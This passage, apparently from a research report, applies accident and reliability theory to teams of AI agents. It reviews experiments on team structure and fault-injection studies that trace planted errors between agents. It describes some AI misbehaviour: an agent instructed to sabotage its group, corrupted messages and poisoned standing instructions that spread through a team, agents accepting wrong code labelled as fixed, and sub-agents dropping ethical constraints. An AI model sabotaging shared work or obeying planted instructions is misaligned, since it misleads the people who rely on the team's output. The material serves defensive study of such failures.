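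Researchers at Berkeley answered Perrow by studying organisations that had mostly avoided the disasters expected of them. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but they found its daily work surprisingly flexible. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior, and was not punished for a false alarm. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, since the same crew can follow central orders most of the time and defer to whoever has the relevant knowledge when something goes wrong.

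The arrangement can break down quickly. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, the submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat partly because a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commander, although their jobs required it. The original studies also have a sampling problem, according to *Organizing for Reliability*, because they covered parts of organisations, such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations, that may not represent the whole.

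The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so a decade without a disaster does not refute it. The opposing theory is also hard to refute, because researchers can stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it has an accident. Still, both theories suggest practical measures for a team of agents. If the shop's release agent publishes code seconds after approval, the system is tightly coupled, and a delay or an easy way to undo a release would loosen the coupling. The shop could also let any agent stop a release, as any sailor can stop a landing. But the sailors are trained at length in when to use that power, and an agent that stops releases too often would soon make the team useless.

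### When extra checkers lower safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies accidents involving nuclear weapons, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe. A backup may fail for the same reason as the original, or cause a new failure that disables both. People may neglect a duty because they assume someone else will do it, or take greater risks because the backup makes them feel protected.

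Challenger's O-rings fit part of this argument. Each joint had two rings, but the cold stiffened both. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped treating the second ring as a dependable backup. But the Commission found that most problem reports still labelled the joint redundant, and managers kept citing redundancy as a reason to accept erosion. The safety staff were also a weak backup. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference, and at two NASA centres the safety staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

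Sah and Stiglitz's formula gives a rough estimate of how much neglect it takes to cancel the benefit of a second checker. With the shop's numbers, one careful checker passes 30% of faulty code and two independent ones pass 9%. If each relaxes because of the other and passes a share $q$, the pair passes $q^2$, which is worse than the single careful checker only when

$$q^2 > 0.3, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.55$$

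So the checkers would have to become nearly twice as careless before adding the second one made the shop less safe. A smaller increase in carelessness would reduce the benefit but still leave the shop safer than it was with one checker.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, reports the best-known experiment on this kind of neglect. Each participant, a student in New York, sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned having seizures and later seemed to have one. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the participant believed were listening, and measured whether and how fast the participant went for help.

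| Believed bystanders, including the participant | Participants | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students couldn't see or hear how the supposed bystanders reacted, so they were not copying anyone's calm. Believing that others could help was enough to hold them back. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset when the experimenter came in, so indifference does not explain their inaction.

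These figures support Sagan only up to a point. If five real bystanders had each gone for help with probability 0.31, independently of one another, the victim would have got help from at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.69^5$, or about 0.84, almost the same as with a single bystander. The four extra people would have made the victim no safer, but no less safe either. The groups were also small, and the students were strangers with no assigned duty to act, unlike a reviewer whose job is to find faults.

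### The problem of many hands

Accidents like Challenger also raise the question of who is morally responsible when many people contributed, most of them only a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Writing about government, he rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility.

One approach is to hold the person at the top responsible. For Challenger, this would be Moore, who did not know about the objections. The other is to hold the whole organisation responsible, which treats the engineers who argued against the launch the same as the managers who overruled them. Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed, based on whether their act or omission made a difference to the outcome (a causal test) and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion that would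 excuse them (a test of will).

By these tests, Reinartz is more to blame than Moore, because he knew of the dispute and chose not to report it to his superiors. Lucas's defence that he was outside the reporting channel looks weak, since nothing stopped him from telling Moore. Moore can say he didn't know, but that excuses him only to the extent that he tried to find out. Anyone who designs or tolerates a reporting system that hides bad news has also contributed. Assigning responsibility this way also makes it less likely that the nearest human operator will be blamed simply for being the last to touch the system.

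A drawback of Thompson's approach is that an inquiry may find that everyone's contribution to a serious harm was small and partly excusable, so nobody is much to blame. This seems quite likely in a team of agents. The shop's coder agent can pass the causal test, but it is doubtful whether any agent has the kind of will the other test requires. If none does, responsibility would have to rest with the people who set up, instructed and supervised the team, each of whom might be several steps away from the error.

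### The limits of hindsight

Case studies are good at showing how an outcome came about. The Commission could trace a single doubt from an engineer in Utah to the point where people stopped passing it on. But investigators study Challenger because it exploded. Shuttles returned safely from 24 earlier launches that went through much the same kind of review, and nobody held hearings on the doubts that NASA set aside before those launches. Without that evidence, nobody can say how often an accident follows when a doubt is lost or set aside. The carrier studies have the opposite bias, because the researchers chose organisations that had done well.

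Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Vaughan notes that many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission, so O-ring damage did not stand out then as it does now. Hindsight weakens the testimony too. Lucas told the Commission he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch, but few officials would say anything else after seven deaths.

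### Mechanisms that could work without fear or ambition

Some of the failures at NASA depended on human motives. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to please a major customer, and NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule. An agent has no contract to lose, but several of the mechanisms need only a division of work and a limited flow of information, so they could plausibly appear in a team of agents.

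| Mechanism | In the human cases | How it could arise among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt disappears in a summary | Managers passed on the decision to launch but not the dispute | A sub-agent returns only a short final message |
| Past deviations become the standard | Each safe flight made erosion seem more acceptable | An agent treats faults approved earlier as permitted |
| The burden of proof shifts | Engineers had to show that the boosters would fail | A prompt tells the reviewer to approve unless it can prove a fault |
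| The checker depends on the checked | Senior reviewers relied on the project's own analysis | The tester builds its test from the coder's notes |
| Subordinates do not object | Sailors did not question their commander | Training favours agreement and obedience |
| Each checker relies on the others | Students left the emergency to other listeners | A prompt mentions that another agent will check the work |
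| Nobody considers the whole | Each level dealt only with its own issues | Each agent sees only its own part of the task |

The evidence for these rows varies. The way a team passes messages is enough to cause the problem in the first row, whatever model the agents run on. The idea that agents would rely on other checkers is more speculative, since a model may not react to a second check as a person would. There is some direct evidence for the last row. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that sub-agents working on narrow problems dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole task.

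Obedience may spread further among agents than among people. Tomašev and colleagues borrow another term from management research, the zone of indifference, for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They warn that a slightly wrong instruction can pass down a long chain of delegation because no agent finds it objectionable enough to question.

Normalised deviance depends on memory, so developers have more control over it. An agent that starts each job with an empty history can't grow used to a fault. But it can read a shared file where earlier agents marked the same fault as "known, acceptable", and take that as the standard. Deleting the file would prevent this, but the shop would lose the record it needs to notice that the faults are becoming more frequent.

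## Experiments that compare team structures on the same tasks

With AI agents, researchers can run the same model on the same tasks many times and change only the team structure, whereas an accident inquiry can study only the organisation that failed. Several research groups have now done this, and their results at first seem to conflict. A hierarchy beat a flat team in some experiments and lost in others.

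### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, covered the widest range of tasks. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 and was later revised. They compared a single agent with independent workers, a hierarchy, a flat group and a hybrid on six sets of tasks. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted four of the sets and eight attempted the other two, for a total of 260 configurations across the five structures. Teams had three workers, plus an orchestrator if the structure required one. Tools and prompts stayed the same throughout. A team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, so each member had less.

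For five of the sets, the table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team took over.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent workers | Hierarchy | Flat group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
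| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth set of tasks, which were done from a command line, independent workers did 1.7% better than a single agent and the hierarchy did 19.2% worse. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, so on this evidence a team is no better than a single agent in general.

Judging from the logs, the effects differ so much probably because some tasks split into independent parts and others don't. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news while a second goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. A single agent has to do these in turn and covers less. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall out of diorite (a type of stone) in three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks into place and craft the wall. The hierarchy assigned the recipe to one agent and had another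 check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where teams did better on work that can run in parallel and often did worse on steps that depend closely on one another.

The bug-fixing and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each because running them is expensive. The margin of error for each configuration is therefore roughly 20 percentage points, so the small differences in the bug-fixing row mean little individually. Kim and colleagues also used identical prompts throughout, which prevents differences in prompts from affecting the comparison but may handicap structures that need their own prompts.

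### Predicting which structure will do best

Kim and colleagues used these results to build a regression, a statistical formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from measurable properties. It explains about 37% of the variance in configurations held out from the fitting. A much simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. Adding the single agent's success rate and all the measurements of how the agents coordinated raises this by only about one percentage point.

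The formula is better at ranking structures than at predicting scores. It identified the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid structure would perform best.

They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination takes just as much work. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that. Results on the same set of tasks aren't independent, and when they allowed for this, the term that would show the benefit of extra agents shrinking went from p = 0.004 to p = 0.105. The term that remained significant showed only that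 teams do well where single agents do well. The bug-fixing and command-line tasks provide better support, since the rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The office work is an exception, because the flat group improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 measures

The most striking numbers in the paper are for "error amplification": 17.2 for independent workers, 7.8 for the flat group, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the hierarchy. It's easy to read these as saying that independent workers make 17 times as many errors as a single agent. They don't, and Kim and colleagues report a second measure that shows it. If $P$ is the share of tasks that succeed, the task-level amplification is the ratio of failure rates:

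$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

On average across all six sets, the single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, the independent workers on 37.0%, and the hierarchy on 46.3%. The independent workers therefore failed about 1.18 times as often as the single agent (0.630/0.534), and the hierarchy about 1.01 times as often.

Kim and colleagues describe the 17.2 figure as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from the tokens in each run's logs. A team could waste a great deal of work and still fail only slightly more often. They also measured factual errors in the output. Independent workers made 4.6% more of these errors than the single agent, while structures in which someone checks the work made 22.7% fewer.

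Nor can 17.2 be the ratio of failure rates in Banu's hub model. The chance that at least one of $n$ workers errs is never more than the sum of their separate chances $p$, so

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n$$

With three workers, the ratio can't exceed 3. The limit is even lower in this data, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have a ratio of 1/0.534, or about 1.87. A ratio of 17.2 would require the single agent to fail on less than 6% of tasks. The hierarchy's 4.4 is also above the limit, so it can't be a ratio of failure rates either.

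It is also unclear what the 17.2 measures. Independent workers exchange no messages, and the paper's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. A mistake by one worker enters the joined output without passing through another agent's work, so this isn't error propagation in the sense used here. Tracing a mistake from agent to agent requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers plant a fault. The amplification factor also didn't significantly predict success on its own in the regression (p = 0.658).

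Independent workers left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% in the flat group and 8.3% in the hierarchy. An orchestrator that sees every part of the work evidently catches gaps that no other agent is in a position to notice. But more communication channels also led to more misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in the hierarchy and 12.4% in the hybrid.

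### A company against a committee

Kim and colleagues found little difference on average between the hierarchy (46.3%) and the flat group (47.7%). In OrgAgent, published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the hierarchy scored much higher. They used three reading tests. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. MuSiQue asks questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and MuSR asks questions about long stories, such as who committed a murder. Each cell below gives the flat group's score and then the hierarchy's, out of 100.

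| Test | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |
| MuSiQue | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| MuSR | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The hierarchy outperformed the flat group in seven of the nine comparisons and did worse on MuSR with two of the three models. It also used 46% to 79% fewer tokens, so its better results didn't come from longer reasoning.

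Some of the gain may come from the way the first two tests are scored. Both use the F1 score, which compares the words of an answer with the words of the correct one. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that belong there and $R$ is the share of the correct words that it includes, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "15 minutes" and an agent writes "It expires after 15 minutes", then $P$ is 2/5, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.57, although the answer is right. A team that writes tersely will therefore score higher than an equally accurate team that writes full sentences. OrgAgent's hierarchy ends with a separate layer that words the answer to suit the test, whereas in the flat group the agent with that job is one of seven in a shared discussion.

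Unanswerable questions also affect the scores, because a system that always answers gets no credit for them. The single agent never declined to answer these questions, and the flat group declined at most 3% of them. The hierarchy declined 19% to 37% in its default setting, which is a valuable improvement for a team that should stop when the brief is unclear. But this can't account for all of the gain in overall score. With GPT-5 mini, the share of unanswerable questions that the team declined rose by about 20 percentage points, while the overall score rose by 35.

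The hierarchy did worst on MuSR, which gives credit only for an exact match, so brevity brings no advantage. This is consistent with wording explaining part of the gain on other tests. Wang and colleagues explain the hierarchy's limited gains on multiple-choice tests differently, saying that a fixed list of answers leaves less for coordination to improve. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also can't isolate the effect of the chain of command, because the hierarchy differed from the flat group in other ways. Its top layer chose how many agents to use and which skills to give them, and its workers could go through five rounds of revision, compared with three for the flat group.

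Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, got nearly the opposite result. They tested four small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered separately, revised their answers after reading the others', and took a majority vote. In the hierarchies, a leader told three subordinates how to approach the question, or passed instructions through two managers to four subordinates. The leader then read the replies and decided alone, and could overrule the majority.

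The flat teams scored higher in 15 of 16 pairings of model and task. The size of their lead is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. On the social questions, the accuracy scores put flat teams about 9.5 points ahead on average, while the statistical test lists a difference of 0.9. On hate speech, one set of figures puts flat teams ahead and the other puts them behind. In both sets, flat teams did better on common sense and strategy.

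This experiment changed both the lines of command and the method of deciding. A vote among several agents cancels some of their separate mistakes, as the formal models predict. A leader running on the same small model has no better judgment than its subordinates, and when it overrules them, the team loses that benefit. Muralidharan and colleagues also point out that their questions don't divide into obvious parts that a leader could assign. A leader has little to contribute to a question that any one agent could answer alone. Testing whether hierarchy itself caused the worse results would require keeping the leader but letting the subordinates vote at the end.

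### Choosing a role and seeing earlier work

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the strongest claim against hierarchy. Its experiments, published in March 2026, cover eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Four ways of organising the agents are relevant here.

- **Coordinator:** one agent reads the task and assigns a role to each of the others, who then work in parallel.
- **Sequential:** the agents work in a fixed order. Each one reads everything the earlier agents produced, then picks its own role or sits out.
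- **Broadcast:** all the agents announce what they intend to do, then decide.
- **Shared:** all the agents decide at the same moment, knowing only which roles they took on earlier tasks.

In Dochkina's pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, the sequential team scored 0.724 and the coordinator's team 0.640. The other two teams scored about 0.51 and 0.50. Dochkina then compared the top two structures on multi-stage projects, such as planning a change to a company's security system, with 16 agents and 120 tasks per model. The sequential team outscored the coordinator's team by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by about 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

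Dochkina concludes that assigning roles in advance is a mistake, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assigning roles. Unlike the coordinator's agents, the sequential agents chose their own roles and could also read finished work before starting their own. No team in the comparison worked in a fixed order with assigned roles, as ChatDev's agents do, so we can't tell how much of the 12% to 14% difference comes from the freedom to choose roles and how much from seeing others' work. Seeing others' work seems to me the more important explanation for the ranking, since agents in the shared arrangement had the most freedom and scored worst.

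The reversal with weaker models supports the same conclusion. When agents chose roles freely in another arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better than with fixed roles, but GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. GLM-5 still gained as much as DeepSeek from the sequential order. Reading earlier work helped every model in the comparison, while choosing a role helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not GLM-5, the weaker model.

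The coordinator also did little managing. It made one plan at the start and never looked at the results, so it couldn't catch mistakes or fill gaps. The online shop's manager agent would be in the same position if it wrote the briefs and then went offline.

Another language model judged all the solutions. It gave each one 1 to 4 marks each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and Dochkina divided the total by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25. Claude's scores of 0.875 and 0.767 correspond to 14 and about 12.3 marks. The gap between them is 14% when measured from zero, but 21% when measured from the lowest possible score. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers, that no humans checked the marks, and that the tasks were synthetic. Agents who read one another's work may well produce a smoother document, and a judge could give it a higher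 score even if the plan is no better.

### When one member knows best

In most of these teams every agent ran on the same model, so no member was much better than the rest. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, asked what happens when one is. They put four agents in a flat group with no assigned roles, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. Then they compared the group with its best member working alone:

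$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{best member's score} - \text{team's score}}{\text{best member's score}}$$

On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, with teams that mixed models of different strength, the gap ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%.

Pappu and colleagues tested whether teams of agents fall short because they can't tell who their expert is or because they know and don't listen. They used exercises from research on human teams, including one in which the group has survived a yacht fire and must rank 15 items by usefulness. One agent received the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking, and the others were told which agent this was in only some of the runs. Telling them helped only a little, even with prompts written to encourage deference. The agents tended to settle on a ranking between the expert's and everyone else's, and larger groups diluted the expert's view further. Earlier studies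 found that human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is, although Pappu and colleagues didn't test human groups.

Voting can help a team whose members are equally accurate and hurt a team with one much stronger member. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, a majority is right 78% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the team would do better to let the first agent answer alone. The teams of small models that Muralidharan and colleagues tested were in the first situation, because each consisted of copies of one model.

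The habit of compromise also protected the group when Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the work. The group lost very little because the other agents compromised with the saboteur just as they had with the expert. A manager who defers to one trusted member would lose that protection if the trust were misplaced. The experiment had no hierarchy, so it doesn't show whether a manager would make better use of an expert.

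Kim and colleagues have some evidence on that point from the web research tasks, where they built hierarchies from a strong and a weak model of the same company. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, though only by 2 to 5 percentage points on 100 tasks. In their detailed comparison, every mixed hierarchy also did worse than one built entirely from the strong model. A team with only a few strong agents should probably have them do the work instead of managing it.

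Agents can also agree too early when none of them is the expert. Lattimer and colleagues, at Northeastern and Stanford, call this settling into an "idea basin", where the agents take up one line of reasoning and stay with it. In December 2026 the researchers reported results on 23 very hard mathematics problems, using GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. It first explored alternative approaches, then had a team check each promising answer.

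Those percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. With so few, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 19% to 55% for the independent agents, 37% to 74% for the team of four and 58% to 90% for the phased organisation. The difference between the phased organisation and the independent agents is probably real, but the team of four may not differ from either. Exploring and checking in phases may also take more computation, which could account for some of the gain. Still, this experiment used a much newer model than the others did, and it shows that organisation can matter a good deal on problems that are hard even for that model.

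The same researchers gained up to 13 points by matching team structure to task, though a typical gain would be smaller. These gains came from a single benchmark, ProgramLab, which suggests that the choice of structure matters even within one kind of work.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hierarchy", which covers four quite different arrangements.

| Study | What the manager did | What the hierarchy competed with | How the researchers scored it |
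|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Assigned parts, checked results and combined them over several rounds | Three peers debating | Success on the task |
| Wang and colleagues | Planned the work and chose the workers; other agents reviewed and worded the answer | Seven peers sharing one discussion | Matching words or exact answers |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Gave instructions, then decided alone | Debate followed by a vote | Correct answers |
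| Dochkina | Assigned roles once | Agents working in turn, each reading earlier work | Marks from a model judge |

Hierarchical teams did worse when the manager replaced a vote with its own opinion, and when it handed out work and never checked it. They did better when the hierarchy broke up a crowded discussion and added a review. These results are compatible with the fairly modest claim that a manager helps by checking work and keeping irrelevant material away from the workers, and that its authority adds little by itself. None of these experiments tests that claim directly. A direct test would keep the same checks and the same flow of information and change only who makes the final decision.

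Differences between tasks also explain some of the variation in results. Financial research divides naturally among specialists, a Minecraft recipe doesn't, and a common-sense question has nothing to divide. This pattern roughly fits Galbraith's theory of matching structure to task, but it doesn't test the theory. Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score, but the scores at the two extremes of the results were nearly the same, at 0.407 for financial analysis and 0.419 for Minecraft planning. They also based the scores partly on how teams had performed, so the scores aren't predictions. Whether a task divides into independent parts explains the results better, but so far researchers have judged that after seeing the results.

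A stronger model leaves a team less room to improve on a single agent, but it may also be better at choosing its own role. Small models did badly under a leader in the experiments by Muralidharan and colleagues, while the small Llama model gained from OrgAgent's hierarchy on two tests out of three, so a model's weakness alone doesn't determine which structure suits it. Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026. If the 45% rule holds, the tasks on which a team helps will keep changing as single agents improve.

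Kim and colleagues fixed the total budget, so each new agent left less for the others, and they concluded that teams of more than three or four would have too little reasoning per agent. Dochkina let the budget grow with the team and found no loss of quality between 64 and 256 agents. But that test used the easiest tasks, on which every team size scored about 0.96, and nearly half the agents in the 256-agent team did nothing. In OrgAgent, the flat group used up to five times as many tokens as the hierarchy, and the single agent used far fewer than either.

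Even careful matching can leave team structures using different numbers of tokens. Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same reasoning budget, and the hierarchy and the single agent succeeded about equally often. But the hierarchy had less than a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Messages between agents probably account for the difference.

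Before adopting a five-agent team, the online shop could run the missing comparison, which is often the cheapest one. It would give a single agent the same total number of tokens as the team, including those used for a final test of its work against the original request. Building a password-reset link is a short job whose steps depend on one another, and teams gained least on that kind of task. If the team still does better, the shop can remove one feature at a time, starting with the separate reviewer, to find out which part of the structure is responsible.

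## Experiments that follow a mistake from one agent to the next

To follow a mistake through a team, researchers put a known error into one agent's output, let the team carry on, and measure how much of the error reaches the end. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it on hardware. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Comparing success rates can show which team does better, but not how a mistake moves through it. The error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 don't show this either, since they measure extra work.

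The online shop could change "15 minutes" to "15 hours" in the coder's notes, run the job 100 times, and count how many releases have the wrong expiry time. It would also need 100 runs without the change, because agents make mistakes of their own.

### One faulty agent in six different teams

In an early study of this kind, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made an agent faulty in two ways. They either rewrote its role prompt so that it would make errors the other agents were unlikely to notice, or intercepted its messages and, by default, replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and did four tasks: writing short programs, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating, and judging which of two answers was better.

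| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater; the solver | 5.5% |
| Flat group | CAMEL, SPP | The assistant; the programmer | 10.5% |
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder in each | 23.7% |

The 5.5% figure for hierarchies is uncertain because the paper's conclusion gives their losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which cannot average 5.5%.

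The systems also differed in much more than structure. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge chooses between them, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has another answer to choose. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchies' result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer, but a hierarchy may have only one version, and a flat team can also have several. The shop's manager has only one coder, so it would get little of the protection that MAD's judge had.

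The labels are also debatable. CAMEL counts as flat, although one of its two agents instructs the other. Both hierarchies ran on all four tasks, but one chain and one flat system ran only on programming, where faulty agents did the most damage (an average loss of 22.6%, against 4.7% in translation). Depending on how the researchers averaged their results, this may have made chains and flat groups look worse. It can't explain the gap between those two, though, because it affected both.

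Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The challenger adds text to each agent's role prompt that lets the agent dispute the work it receives. The inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of programs that Self-collaboration, a chain of analyst, coder and tester, wrote correctly.

| Planted errors | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
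|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| From a faulty role prompt | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Put into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the chain recovered 96.4% of what it had lost because of the faulty role prompt. With the challenger alone, it recovered 83%, without any change in who passes work to whom. Much of the chain's weakness therefore came from prompts that limited agents to their own part of the work.

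Permission to object helps only if agents check the code itself. All six systems accepted wrong code when it carried a comment that the bug had been fixed. Some planted errors improved the result, because an obvious mistake led another agent to demand a rewrite that also fixed an older bug. The measured losses are therefore the damage from the planted errors minus the benefit of any extra checking they prompted.

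### How a false number becomes an approved conclusion

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed planted errors through a chain of four agents that wrote reports on company accounts. A researcher extracted figures, an analyst did calculations with them, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer approved the report. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

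In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, and the planted figure is $71.2 billion. At this stage the error is a *raw fact*, which anyone with the accounts can check by comparing two numbers. The analyst then uses the planted figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% from the year before. The error is now *derived*, and checking it means finding the earlier figure and redoing the calculation. Next the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, making the error part of a *narrative*. The reviewer has no source documents and can check only whether the report is consistent. It is, so the reviewer approves it, and the error becomes *invisible*.

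Singh and Pawar then put a gate at each handoff, a simple program that compares the numbers in the text with reference values. They define the escape probability at a handoff as the share of planted errors that its gate misses. The last two columns below combine their detection rates with their counts of false numbers still in the text.

| Handoff | State of the error | Escape probability | False numbers still present | Share of those caught |
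|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff. But judging by their margins of error, they seem to have calculated this share from all 346 planted numbers, including those no longer in the text. The last gate caught 10.7% of the original errors when only 24.6% remained, or about 43% of those it could have caught. Errors seem harder to catch once they are in prose, but much less so than the escape probabilities suggest.

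To predict how many errors survive all three gates, Singh and Pawar multiply the escape probabilities:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

Multiplying the gates' miss rates gives 246 of 1,000 planted errors remaining after the first gate, 119 after the second and 106 after the third. In the experiment, 162 in 1,000 (16.2%) survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to differences in how agents write numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B". The multiplication also assumes that a gate's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on whether earlier gates missed it. The first gate detected 75.4% of the errors and all three together detected only 76.9%, so the later gates mostly caught errors that the first had already found. Correlated reviewers cause the same problem in Sah and Stiglitz's formulas.

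Without any gates, 60.7% of the false numbers reached the final report. With a single gate at the end, 58.4% did, compared with 16.2% when gates between agents passed corrections on to the next agent. Singh and Pawar take this as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the two setups differed in more than timing, because the gate at the end could only detect errors. A fair comparison would let the final gate send the report back for correction.

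Another of their tests gives better support for checking early. Without the source documents, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false numbers in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. This drop may overstate how much harder the errors became to detect, because agents sometimes leave a figure out and a detector can't flag a missing number.

Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran chains of up to three agents on general knowledge topics and scored how much of each answer lacked factual support. In three-agent chains, this score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, although factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Their agents saw the original question and every earlier answer, while Singh and Pawar's agents saw only the previous agent's text. That difference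 probably matters, but the two studies also used different tasks, models and scoring.

### When the whole team adopts the same falsehood

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, study what they call false consensus, in which the share of agents that rely on a false claim passes a set threshold and stays above it. They model the spread like an infection. If $s_i(t)$ is the chance that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, then

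$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product covers every agent $j$ whose messages reach agent $i$. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it on with probability $\beta$ and drops it with probability $\delta$. In flat groups, the experiments gave a $\beta$ of about 0.37, so an agent that hears the claim from one colleague would adopt it 37% of the time, and one that hears it from three would adopt it 75% of the time ($1-0.63^3$). The estimated $\delta$ was only 0.025, so agents rarely dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

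Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of six systems, including some with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

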